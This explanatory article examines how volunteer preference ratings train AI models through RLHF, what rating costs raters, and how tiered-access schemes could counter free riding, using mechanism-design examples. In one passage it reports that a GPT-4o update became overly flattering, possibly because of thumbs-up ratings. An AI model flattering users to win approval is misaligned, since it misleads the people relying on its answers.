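# Tiered access as a reward for volunteer raters of AI models

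## How do human ratings train a model, and what do they cost the rater?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Some raters are paid, while others volunteer in exchange for use of the models they help to improve. Tiered access is a way of organising this volunteer work, in which the developer offers several levels of use and sets the amount of rating required for each. Whether such a scheme can keep ratings honest and retain raters is mostly a question in the economics of shared goods, but it also depends on how ratings are used in training and how much of a burden rating places on the people who do it.

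### From one label to a trained model

The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Then people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

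Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The language model drafts two replies. Answer A sympathises and suggests one quick practice run and some rest. Answer B tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A rater (anyone who judges a model's outputs, paid or not) reads both and picks A. That choice is a label, and the developer stores it as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early work recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but the training still reduced each rating to A or B.

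Why compare at all, when raters could give marks out of ten? Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the usual reason: people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph, but they can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. The numbers have to come from somewhere, though, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, supplies them. It gives each answer a hidden score, r, and assumes that

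P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores one point more than B, e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of labels will favour A. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of two gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

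The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. To fit it, the developer runs both answers through it, calculates the probability it gave to the rater's choice, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all the labels. For the pair with a gap of one, a label for A carries a penalty of 0.31 and widens the gap with a force of 0.27, the probability the reward model gave to the other outcome. A label for B carries a penalty of 1.31 and narrows the gap with a force of 0.73. So a label that contradicts the reward model pushes nearly three times as hard as one that agrees with it, which is useful if the rater has noticed something but not if the rater clicked at random. If one label in five came from raters choosing at random,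 a true preference of 73% would appear in the data as 68%, and the fitted gap would shrink from 1 to about 0.78.

The last step no longer needs the rater. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer gives the language model a prompt, rates its responses according to the reward signals, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. The reward model therefore scores many answers that no person has read, based on labels people gave to other answers.

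*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes developers training reward models on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers. Rawat points out that pooling the choices of people who disagree does not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting single score depends on who took part and how the developer combined their labels, and this can give raters a reason to misreport what they think.

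### Who rates, and how much of it machines now do

Paid contractors supply much of the deliberate rating. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through a labelling company that recruits raters and delivers their work in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000.

Ordinary users rate replies while using a chatbot, occasionally by choosing the better of two, or by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under one. Developers use some of these ratings only to evaluate models and others to train them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, using thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model's answers had become too flattering. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, since people sometimes favour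 agreeable answers.

Volunteers rate models deliberately, as contractors do, but are unpaid. Some use public sites such as Arena, where visitors compare answers from unnamed models. Lambert lists how volunteers' labels differ from professionals' among the field's open questions.

Developers now also ask language models which answer is better and use their choices as labels. In the November 2026 revision of his book, Lambert says a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI costs less than a cent. AI labels are also cheaper for simpler work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying people about 8 cents for each judgement of whether a TikTok comment was hateful, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or roughly a tenth of a cent each.

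Human labels are still used, but in a narrower role. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but biased, so their errors all lean the same way. Academic results show AI preference labels performing comparably, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix behind the latest models is not public. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a family of reward models, documents one mix in which people checked fewer than 500,000 pairs and software curated tens of millions more. The human-checked pairs were a couple of percent of the final pool but, according to the paper, produced most of the gain in performance. Other work that Lambert reviews gets the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI. If that becomes standard practice, the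 labels worth asking volunteers for will tend to be the ones that are tiresome to give.

### What a label costs the person who gives it

Time is the easiest burden to measure, and it varies a lot. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, averaging about 57 seconds an item. Explaining the judgement aloud afterwards took roughly five times as long. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for a single A-or-B choice, because the queries were deliberately difficult and the raters had to read two long answers carefully. A hundred labels would take about an hour and a half at the first speed and more than eleven and a half hours at the second. A scheme that counts labels regardless of kind would treat these as equal contributions.

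Some of the time spent rating is also dull. Raters compare two answers at a time, so about half of what they read is the answer they think is worse. Often the two hardly differ, and sometimes both are wrong. Someone who came to use the model for their own work gets little from reading such pairs.

Some ratings require expertise. A rater who cannot follow a proof cannot judge which of two proofs is better, so for mathematics and programming a developer needs people whose time is already in demand. Lambert reports that buyers must book this kind of rating weeks ahead. An expert who volunteers an hour gives up more than other raters do, and each label probably takes longer too.

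Speakers of languages with few raters carry a different burden because fewer people share the work. The nearest evidence comes from content moderation, the job of deciding what a social media platform should remove. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that moderators who work in Kiswahili, Tamil, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic are often overworked and underpaid. That finding describes employment conditions and doesn't measure the burden of labeling one more item, and a volunteer's burden could be lighter or heavier.

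The harm from reading disturbing material is much better documented. Developers need people to judge violent, sexual and hateful outputs so that models learn to avoid them. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and studied a smaller group in the United States. In both groups about 26% of the moderators had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 48.5% had probable depression. In the American study, the moderators' post-traumatic symptoms were far more severe, by one and a half standard deviations, than those of a comparison group of data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see much graphic content. That study had only 45 participants in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the difference suggests that the harm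 comes from the material and the way the work is run, and that labelling itself is fairly harmless.

Chatbot raters mostly read, while moderators mostly look at images and video, but the two jobs overlap. Abdelkadir and colleagues recount that Kenyan moderators went on to label written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for ChatGPT's safety screening. Their survey of 134 moderators across Africa found 55% in moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress, and from interviews they attribute much of this to pay, insecure contracts and poor support. Equidem, a labour rights group, reports similar harms in *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in four countries. Scale AI, a large labelling company, told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers of such topics in advance and lets them stop a task at any time. Volunteers are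 free to stop anyway, and would be sensible to use that freedom.

Loss of privacy is the burden that raters are least likely to notice. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they give feedback on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has a similar rule for its consumer products, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, though it detaches the user's identity before anyone uses the conversation. A rating at the end of a long exchange about a divorce therefore gives away much more than a rating on a request for a pasta recipe.

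### Free riding, and rules against it

Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared good but leaves the upkeep to others. For example, if the residents of a street own a shed of tools together and spend some Saturdays repairing them, a resident who borrows the tools but never helps with repairs is free riding. This is tempting because one person's absence barely affects the state of the tools, but if enough people stay away, the tools rust.

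The residents elect a committee, which locks the shed and sets some rules. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what each person gives and gets based on what they say or do. The committee's mechanism has two memberships. Full members work four hours a month and may borrow whatever they like, while light members work one hour and may borrow two tools.

Two residents are interested, a carpenter and a parent of twins. They differ in type, meaning how much they gain from borrowing and how much they mind an hour of work. Each knows their own type, but the committee knows neither. Suppose that, compared with renting from a shop, full membership is worth $60 a month to the carpenter and light membership is worth $35. The carpenter minds an hour of mending as much as losing $10. For the parent, full membership is worth $22 and light membership $20, and an hour of mending is as bad as losing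 $15.

The participation constraint requires that everyone do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. The rules meet it, since the carpenter gains $20 from full membership and the parent gains $5 from the light one. Incentive compatibility requires that nobody do better by posing as a different type. The rules fail this test because the carpenter can pose as an occasional borrower, take the light membership and gain $25 instead of $20. The committee can fix this by cutting light membership to one tool a month. If that is worth $25 to the carpenter and $18 to the parent, the carpenter would gain only $15 by posing and so takes the full membership. The parent still joins but, despite having done nothing wrong, gains $3 instead of $5 because of what the carpenter might otherwise do.

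With AI models, the model takes the place of the shed, and labels take the place of Saturday hours. A rater's type is how much they gain from using the model and how much rating costs them. Their benefit-cost ratio is the gain from full use divided by the cost of a full contribution. An access tier pairs an amount of use with an amount of rating, as each membership did. The temptation to free ride is stronger than on the street, because a hundred labels would be only about one part in five thousand of a pool the size of Skywork's half a million checked pairs. The developer can also observe even less than the committee could. A rater who reports that each label takes seven minutes may be a specialist working through a proof, or may just want the same access for less work.

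## Is volunteer feedback a public good?

In economics, a public good has two properties: one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can stop people from using it. Street lighting is a common example. The shed of tools has neither property, since two residents cannot use the same saw at once and the committee can lock the shed. Labels come closer because using one does not use it up, but whoever holds a label can sometimes keep other people from benefiting.

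### Who can use a label, and who profits from it

After one developer trains a reward model on a set of labels, the next developer can still use the same labels, and copying the file is almost free. Running the finished model costs money because every answer takes computing time. But if the labels improved the answers, they improved them for all users at once, and one person's better answer doesn't make anyone else's worse.

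LAION, a German non-profit, started a volunteer project called OpenAssistant to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. LAION has since published the final dataset for anyone to download, so it can no longer exclude anyone, including companies that contributed nothing. A company that keeps its labels private and trains a commercial model on them can refuse service to anyone. *The future of open human feedback*, by Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, reports that the leading AI laboratories collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves. Most feedback is therefore an excludable public good, meaning that use does not deplete it but its owner can still exclude people.

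Arena, the site where visitors compare unnamed models, falls somewhere in between. Anyone can read the rankings based on visitors' votes, but the company keeps most of the votes private. In January 2026, *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, from Arena (then called LMArena), reported 50 million votes over several months and 145,000 comparisons released as open data, about 0.3% as many. Arena's *FAQ* says the company also shares conversations with model providers, after removing identifying details, and sells evaluations based on users' feedback. The same vote can therefore contribute to both a public ranking and a report that only a paying customer sees.

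Arena appears to capture some of the surplus from volunteers' votes, meaning the value of the votes beyond the effort of giving them. In June 2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported annualised revenue of $100 million and 82 million votes to date. A year's revenue at that rate would come to about $1.22 for every vote ever cast on the site, which is close to the lowest price Lambert gives for a paid human label. Arena has to cover its own costs from that revenue, but investors evidently expect plenty to be left over, since they valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

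Voters get no share of the money. They get free use of the models, including some not yet released, and can read the rankings. That may well be a good trade for a minute's work, but not every voter knows they are making one. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that many people "still see us as like an open-source project". It also reports that he sees Arena as competing for the same customers' money as the big labelling companies, whose raters expect to be paid.

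### Why people give too few ratings

Suppose a model has 1,000 users, and one more rating would improve it by an amount worth 0.1 cent to each of them. Giving the rating takes effort worth 10 cents. The rating is worth a dollar to all the users combined, so the group gains 90 cents overall. But the rater gets back only 0.1 cent for 10 cents of effort, a net loss of 9.9 cents. If all 1,000 users gave one such rating, each would get a dollar's worth of improvement for 10 cents of effort. Even then, any one user would be 9.9 cents better off not rating and relying on the other 999.

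Self-interested volunteers stop when one more rating is worth less to them than the effort it takes. The group would benefit most if they continued until one more rating was worth less to everyone combined than that effort, so the shortfall grows with the number of people who benefit from the ratings. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proves a general version of this result.

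To see how large the shortfall can get, suppose the nth rating is worth 100/n cents to each user. The first is worth a dollar, the tenth 10 cents and the thousandth 0.1 cent, as in the example above. Self-interested users will give about ten ratings in total. The best number for the group is 10,000, because the ten-thousandth rating is worth 0.01 cent to each user and so 10 cents to all 1,000. If the model gains another 1,000 users, the best number rises to 20,000, but the volunteers still stop at about ten.

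The users in this example are identical. Buterin and colleagues show that when people differ, only the person who most values one more contribution influences how much the group gets, and the others contribute nothing.

One remedy is exclusion, where the developer gives access only to people who rate. Buterin and colleagues consider exclusion costly to impose and wasteful, because it turns away people who would have benefited. Someone who values the model at 5 cents will not do 10 cents' worth of rating, and so loses 5 cents of value even though their access would have left other users no worse off. A developer could instead use AI labels to make up for the missing ratings. But as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this shifts decisions about how a model should behave away from the people who contribute data and toward the AI judge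 and whoever writes its instructions.

### How much volunteers have given, and how few of them gave it

The model above predicts ten ratings, but Arena has 82 million, so something else must motivate people to vote. It is harder to say how many of Arena's visitors take part. The company's June figures include more than 700 million conversations, or about 12 votes for every 100. This doesn't mean that 12% of visitors vote and 88% free ride, because one visitor can have many conversations.

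Dividing Arena's total votes by its total conversations would not show what share of visitors vote. Some conversations take place in Direct Mode, where visitors chat with a single model of their choice and cannot vote. In the anonymous comparisons, a visitor can vote several times in one chat, because Arena brings in new models after each vote. If 100 conversations produced 12 votes, perhaps 88 of them took place in Direct Mode and every visitor who had the chance to vote did so. Or perhaps one visitor cast all 12 votes in a single long chat, and the visitors in the other 99 could have voted but didn't.

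Two older projects give a better idea of who does the work. In OpenAssistant, which ran for most of 2023, volunteers wrote both sides of imaginary conversations with an AI assistant, then rated and ranked each other's messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers. A small number of "power users" contributed a significant share of the data, so the dataset probably reflects their values and interests more than other people's.

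The volunteers also preferred some tasks to others. So many wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers had to use a lottery to choose which prompts to continue. When the paper came out, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of an opening prompt with no reply yet. Writing a good reply took more work, so the organisers awarded more points for it. They also considered giving people with high scores preferential access to the more engaging tasks, which would have been a small tiered-access scheme.

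OpenAssistant closed in October 2023. Willison (2023) reports that its founder, Yannic Kilcher, considered the dataset a success because other teams had trained models on it, but said the project could no longer justify the burden of running its infrastructure and moderation teams. The existing labels remain free to use, but the project no longer collects new ones.

Aya, a year-long project led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, asked volunteers to write and correct examples of good answers in their own languages. The volunteers faced much the same choice about whether to help as raters do, though they produced examples rather than preference labels. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people from 119 countries registered, and that the dataset has 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Five people or fewer wrote everything in 12 of those languages,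 including Zulu and Sindhi, which had one contributor each.

A small group of volunteers is fragile. The Burmese effort began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out. Mistakes also have more effect in a small group, whereas dozens of contributors would dilute them. One contributor, who did not understand what a prompt was, submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic, using the beginning of a passage as the prompt and the rest as the answer. The organisers released the Aya dataset under a licence that allows commercial use, and *Aya Model* (2024) describes how it helped to train an open multilingual model.

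Volunteer research projects have the same imbalance. Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven projects in which members of the public help scientists, for instance by classifying images. Physics Today's *Despite low user retention citizen science efforts cut costs* (2015) summarizes their main finding, that the top 10% of contributors do about 80% of the work and most people who try a project never come back. On those figures, the average contributor in the top 10% does about 36 times as much as the average contributor outside it. *Setting up crowd science projects* adds that the top contributors also tend to work more efficiently.

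Buterin and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this pattern, in which the keenest people contribute and the others leave the work to them. The same pattern would appear if most people simply found the work boring. Either way, a developer who relies on volunteers needs to know which ones are leaving. If 1,000 volunteers divide the work as volunteers in crowd science do, losing ten typical members of the top hundred removes 8% of the labels, while losing ten typical members of the other nine hundred removes about 0.2%.

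### Why labels go stale

Labels do not wear out with use, but they go out of date, partly because the models change. If raters mostly preferred clear answers to garbled ones, the reward model learns to spot garbled answers, which is useful while the language model produces a lot of them. Once the language model stops producing them, the reward model must compare clear answers that differ in ways the raters may never have considered.

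OpenAssistant offers some indirect evidence that each new model makes old labels a little less relevant. Its volunteers ranked messages written by other volunteers, whereas the raters for OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project ranked answers written by the model that OpenAI was training. Reinforcement learning improved OpenAI's models across the board, but it improved OpenAssistant's only on some tests. Köpf and colleagues suspect that the source of the ranked answers explains part of the difference, although they had not tested this. If they are right, a label is worth most when it concerns the kind of answer that the current model writes.

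What users ask for also changes. LMArena says about 70% of the prompts on Arena each month are new. Last month's labels can still be useful for new prompts when users want a familiar kind of help. But people start using models for new things, and an answer that was correct when a rater chose it can become wrong, as when an election changes the prime minister.

Suppose a pool of labels loses a tenth of its value each month. To keep the pool as useful as 10,000 fresh labels, people have to add 1,000 new ones every month, or one from each user in the earlier example. If they stop, after a year the pool is only as useful as about 2,800 fresh labels. One big donation is therefore not enough, and any scheme for collecting feedback has to give people a reason to keep contributing.

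### What if people like rating?

The free-rider model treats rating purely as a burden, but many people seem to enjoy it or find it useful. LMArena argues that its votes "come from intrinsic motivation" because it offers no payment. The claim has some merit, since visitors can use the models for free whether or not they vote. But voting does bring a small private reward, because Arena reveals the names of the two models straight afterwards. If learning the names is worth 11 cents to a visitor, it outweighs the 10 cents of effort, so the visitor votes out of self-interest and other users benefit for free. A few visitors may have a worse motive, such as pushing a favourite model up the rankings.

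Crowd science supports the more optimistic view. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* describes Zooniverse, a platform where more than a million registered contributors help scientists without pay or formal acknowledgement. They are anonymous and rarely interact, so reputation probably doesn't motivate them. Aya's volunteers were less solitary. Singh and colleagues describe them as motivated by community, identity and social justice, and more than one worked on examples with their grandparents.

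OpenAssistant surveyed its volunteers, and of the 270 who answered, 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging and almost 96% were glad to have contributed. But the organisers advertised the survey on the project's chat channel, so it probably missed most of the people who had become bored and left. Even among those who answered, 41% found the tasks repetitive.

The simple free-rider model underestimates people's willingness to rate at all, but it better predicts which labels will be missing. People who rate for fun stop when they no longer enjoy it, even if another label would be very useful to other users. This is how OpenAssistant could have tens of thousands of spare opening prompts while it was still offering extra points for replies.

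Enjoyment may not last long enough to keep the labels up to date, either. Aya's contributors were active for an average of five days in a year-long project. *Participation dynamics in crowd based knowledge production*, another study of seven crowd-science projects, begins by noting that it is unclear how strong or sustainable interest is as a motive. *Quantifying online citizen science* traced more than 14 million participants across two decades and found that participation in crowdsourcing projects had declined after rapid growth in the early 2000s. Participation in projects that record observations of nature kept growing, perhaps because many of those people would have gone birdwatching anyway.

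*The future of open human feedback* proposes to make rating more like that, with people giving feedback to specialised models that they use themselves and getting better answers in return. This would strengthen the selfish reason to rate, though possibly not by enough. If 50 people instead of 1,000 shared the dollar of value from one rating, the rater's share would rise from 0.1 cent to 2 cents, which is still less than the 10 cents that the effort costs.

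## What is the best volunteer scheme without money?

The shed committee in the earlier example found two workable memberships by adjusting its rules, but it couldn't tell whether one membership or five would have served the residents better. In *Collective Upkeep*, the economists Madsen and Shmaya (2025) work out how a designer should run a shared good when its users maintain it with their own effort and nobody pays anybody. They find that the designer never needs more than two tiers.

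### A machine that its users repair

In their model, the shared good is a machine that benefits its users only while it works. It breaks down at random and stays broken until the users have put in enough effort to repair it. The designer decides how much each member may use the machine and how much each must contribute, and wants the members to be as well off as possible on average.

A member's payoff is

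R·u − P·c,

where R is the share of the time that the member uses the machine and P is the share of the time that the member spends contributing. The benefit of using it all the time is u, and the cost of contributing all the time is c. Someone with u = 5 and c = 1 who uses the machine 30% of the time and contributes 70% of the time gets 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. Anyone who stays out gets zero.

Uptime, Q, is the share of the time that the machine works. Over the long run, repairs have to keep pace with breakdowns, which gives the balance condition:

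ρ·Q = total contributions.

Here ρ (rho) is the rate at which a working machine breaks. Madsen and Shmaya set the group's total size to 1, so the total is the average of P across members. If ρ is 1 and the machine works half the time, the average member has to contribute half the time.

Two physical limits also apply. Nobody can use a broken machine, so R is at most Q, and nobody can repair a working one, so P is at most 1 − Q. The second limit caps contributions more tightly as the machine improves, because a machine that rarely breaks needs few repairs.

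The problem is easy when all members are alike, and harder when they differ. If identical members all contribute whenever the machine is broken, uptime is 1/(1 + ρ), and each member has a net benefit as long as the benefit-cost ratio, u/c, is greater than ρ. The machine is worth repairing under the same condition, so the best scheme for the group also benefits every member.

### When the designer can give orders

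Suppose first that the designer knows everyone's type and can compel people to take part. Economists call the best outcome under these conditions the first-best. Everyone gets full access, so R = Q, because one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. The designer then asks for full contributions from every member whose cost is below a threshold, y, and for nothing from the rest. The threshold is the value of a repair to the whole group, and it solves

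ū − ρ·y = the average of max(y − c, 0),

where ū is the average benefit of use. The left side is the net value of a moment when the machine works. The members enjoy using it, but it may break, and then they need a repair worth y. The right side is the net value of a moment when the machine is broken, when each contributor supplies repairs worth y at a cost of c. If ρ rises, the threshold falls, since a repair that won't last is worth less.

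Madsen and Shmaya give an example with three equally common types of user, here called keen, moderate and casual. Contributing costs each of them 1, and ρ is also 1. Full-time use is worth 5 to a keen user, 1 to a moderate user and 0.1 to a casual user, so the average benefit is about 2.03. The equation becomes 2.03 − y = y − 1, which gives a threshold of about 1.52. Everyone's cost is below the threshold, so they all contribute whenever the machine is broken. The balance condition is then Q = 1 − Q, and uptime is 0.5.

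A keen user gets 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2. A moderate user gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a casual user gets 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. The average is 0.517, the highest any scheme can reach here. But the threshold depends only on how burdensome each person finds contributing, so casual users do as much work as keen ones for a fiftieth of the benefit, and they will leave if they can.

### When members can leave

Now suppose the designer still knows everyone's type but can't compel anyone to stay. The participation constraint is R·u − P·c ≥ 0, so nobody with full access will contribute more than Q·u/c. The designer therefore asks each contributor for the smaller of that amount and the cap, 1 − Q. Members whose cost is above a threshold still contribute nothing.

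In the three-type example, keen users contribute the full 1 − Q, moderate users will contribute at most Q, and casual users at most 0.1Q. Balance requires 3Q = (1 − Q) + Q + 0.1Q, so 2.9Q = 1 and uptime is about 0.345. Keen users contribute 0.655 and get a payoff of 1.07. Moderate users contribute 0.345 and casual users 0.034, and both get a payoff of exactly zero. Average welfare is 0.356, about 30% less than if nobody could leave.

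The freedom to leave can also raise uptime. Madsen and Shmaya show this with a second example, in which people's costs differ as well as their benefits. It can be read as a group of three people whose contributions add up, with ρ = 5.5. The first person has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1.25, the second 4 and 2, and the third 3 and 3. The first-best threshold is 2.7, so the first two do all the repairs and the third does none. Uptime is 0.267, but the second person is 0.4 worse off than outside the group. To keep that person, the designer reduces their contribution from 0.73 to 0.57 and asks the third for 0.29. Uptime rises to 0.286, but the group's combined payoff falls from 2.15 to 1.96 because the third person's cost of repairs is so high.

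The person in the middle is the problem in this example, and Madsen and Shmaya prove that this is typical when people with lower costs also have higher benefit-cost ratios. People with the lowest costs gain enough to contribute willingly, and the designer doesn't want contributions from those with the highest costs. The designer does want contributions from the people in between, but they don't value the machine enough to contribute willingly.

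Neither scheme restricts anyone's access. Restricting access would be wasteful, for the reason Buterin and colleagues gave against exclusion, and would give people another reason to leave.

### When members can also misreport their type

In practice, the designer usually doesn't know who would enjoy the machine most. Suppose the designer tries to run the previous scheme by asking members what type they are. A keen user who claims to be casual keeps full access while contributing 0.034 instead of 0.655, which raises their payoff from 1.07 to 1.69. If everyone claimed to be casual, contributions would cover only a tenth of the repairs needed.

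The remedy, as with the shed committee, is to give less access for smaller contributions. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, makes the same point about shared goods that people pay for with money, where excluding people who place a low value on the good gives others less reason to imitate them. Restricting access saves nothing directly and is worthwhile only because it reduces what people gain by lying.

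Madsen and Shmaya prove that the best scheme of this kind has at most two tiers. One offers full access for a large contribution, and the other, if there is one, offers partial access for a smaller contribution. People sort themselves by benefit-cost ratio, with the highest ratios in the full tier, the next highest in the partial tier and the lowest outside the group. When there are two tiers, people in the full tier contribute as much as the cap allows.

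In the three-type example, let the partial tier give access r. A moderate user's benefit equals their cost, so the most they will contribute for this access is also r. Keen users contribute 1 − Q. If casual users stay out, balance requires 3Q = (1 − Q) + r, so r = 4Q − 1. Keen users must also do at least as well in the full tier as in the partial one, so 5Q − (1 − Q) must be at least 5r − r. Substituting for r gives 10Q ≤ 3. The highest possible uptime is therefore 0.3, with r = 0.2.

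The constraints are easy to check:

- A keen user gets 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 = 0.8 from the full tier and 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the partial tier. This is a tie, so incentive compatibility only just holds.
- A moderate user gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 from the partial tier, the same as from leaving, so participation only just holds. The full tier would give 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.
- A casual user would get 0.02 − 0.2 = −0.18 from the partial tier and 0.03 − 0.7 = −0.67 from the full one, and so leaves.
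- Average contributions are (0.7 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.3, which matches uptime, as the balance condition requires when ρ is 1.

If the designer could offer only one tier with full access, the scheme would have to exclude moderate users. They would contribute at most Q each, and if keen users contributed the same amount, the average would be only two-thirds of Q. With keen users alone, 3Q = 1 − Q, so uptime is 0.25 and each keen user contributes 0.75.

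The table compares the four schemes, and each pair shows access, then contribution. Madsen and Shmaya give the allocations for the first-best and for two tiers, and the other figures follow from their constraints.

| Scheme | Uptime | Keen | Moderate | Casual | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best, nobody can leave | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.517 |
| Types known, free to leave | 0.345 | 0.345, 0.655 | 0.345, 0.345 | 0.345, 0.034 | 0.356 |
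| Types private, two tiers | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.20 | out | 0.267 |
| Types private, one full-access tier | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | out | out | 0.167 |

Adding the partial tier to a one-tier scheme raises average welfare by 60%, but the moderate users who join that tier still have a payoff of zero. Their contributions raise uptime, and the payoff for keen users rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because they contribute slightly less and get slightly more in return.

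By the same arithmetic, adding a free tier that requires no rating lowers average welfare. Suppose the designer lets anyone who asks use the model 0.05 of the time. Moderate users can now get 0.05 without rating, so the partial tier has to leave them at least that well off, and the full tier has to become more generous too. The best design then has an uptime of 0.275, with partial access of 0.15 for a contribution of 0.10. Average welfare falls from 0.267 to 0.235, and casual users, for whom the free tier exists, gain only 0.005 each.

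### Would a sliding scale be better?

Instead of using two tiers, a developer could give each rater access in proportion to the number of labels they provide. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, analyses a similar rule for identical users who contribute data. If everyone receives equal performance, users are tempted to free ride. If performance is proportional to contribution, contributing more data also gives the user a larger share of the total, so the incentive to contribute is stronger.

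The incentive to contribute is too strong in that model because part of each user's reward comes out of everyone else's share. Identical users therefore contribute more than is good for them as a group. The model also treats performance as a fixed total to divide among users, but an AI model can answer one person well without answering another badly.

A single rate of contribution for access also works poorly because users differ. In the three-type example, moderate users will contribute at most 1 unit for each unit of access. If everyone faces that rate, keen users take full access and contribute only Q, the same as moderate users, and the two groups together supply two-thirds of the upkeep. At any higher rate, moderate users leave. The two-tier scheme avoids this by setting two rates. The first 0.2 of access requires a contribution of 0.2, or 1 per unit, and the last 0.1 requires another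 0.5, or 5 per unit. Only keen users find the last part worth the extra contribution. Giving the same amount of extra access for every extra label would be simpler and look fairer, but it would lose either the moderate users or much of what keen users are willing to contribute.

### Where does the second tier come from?

Earlier work on shared goods that people pay for with money leads to a simpler scheme. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, shows that if a voluntary scheme can't exclude people, the amount it can provide becomes small relative to the ideal as more people join, under a standard assumption about how benefits and costs grow. If it can exclude people, the amount stays above some fixed fraction of the ideal. Norman (2004), the published version of Norman's paper, finds that in a large group the designer can come close to the best possible result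 by providing a fixed amount of the good and charging a fixed fee for access. The fee is the same for everyone if the designer can't tell people apart in advance.

Madsen and Shmaya attribute the difference to their cap on contributions. People can pay as much money as they are willing to, but a volunteer can't repair a machine that is already working. To see why a cap matters, suppose that 50 of 100 volunteers would give up to three hours a week for full use of a model, and the other 50 would give up to half an hour. Without a cap, an organiser who wants as many hours as possible asks for three hours each, gets 150 hours from the enthusiasts, and shuts out everyone else. Adding a lower tier for fewer hours would reduce the total, because the enthusiasts would want it too, and the organiser would have to ask them for less to keep them in the top tier.

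Now suppose nobody can give more than one hour. Because of the cap, the enthusiasts give only one hour for full access that is worth three hours to them, a net benefit of two hours. The organiser can therefore add a second tier that offers 80% of full access for 0.4 hours without losing the enthusiasts from the full tier. The second tier would give them a net benefit of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 hours, the same as they have now, so they have no reason to switch. The other 50 volunteers join the second tier, and the total rises from 50 hours to 70.

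That argument holds when the organiser's goal and the cap are both fixed, but in Madsen and Shmaya's three-type example, two tiers beat one even without the cap. Suppose people could contribute without limit and keep the machine working all the time. With a single tier, each keen user would have to contribute 3 units and the others would leave, giving average welfare of 0.667. With two tiers, keen users would each contribute 2.33 units for full access and moderate users 0.67 units for two-thirds of it, giving average welfare of 0.889. Partial access is two-thirds of full access with or without the cap, which here only limits total access.

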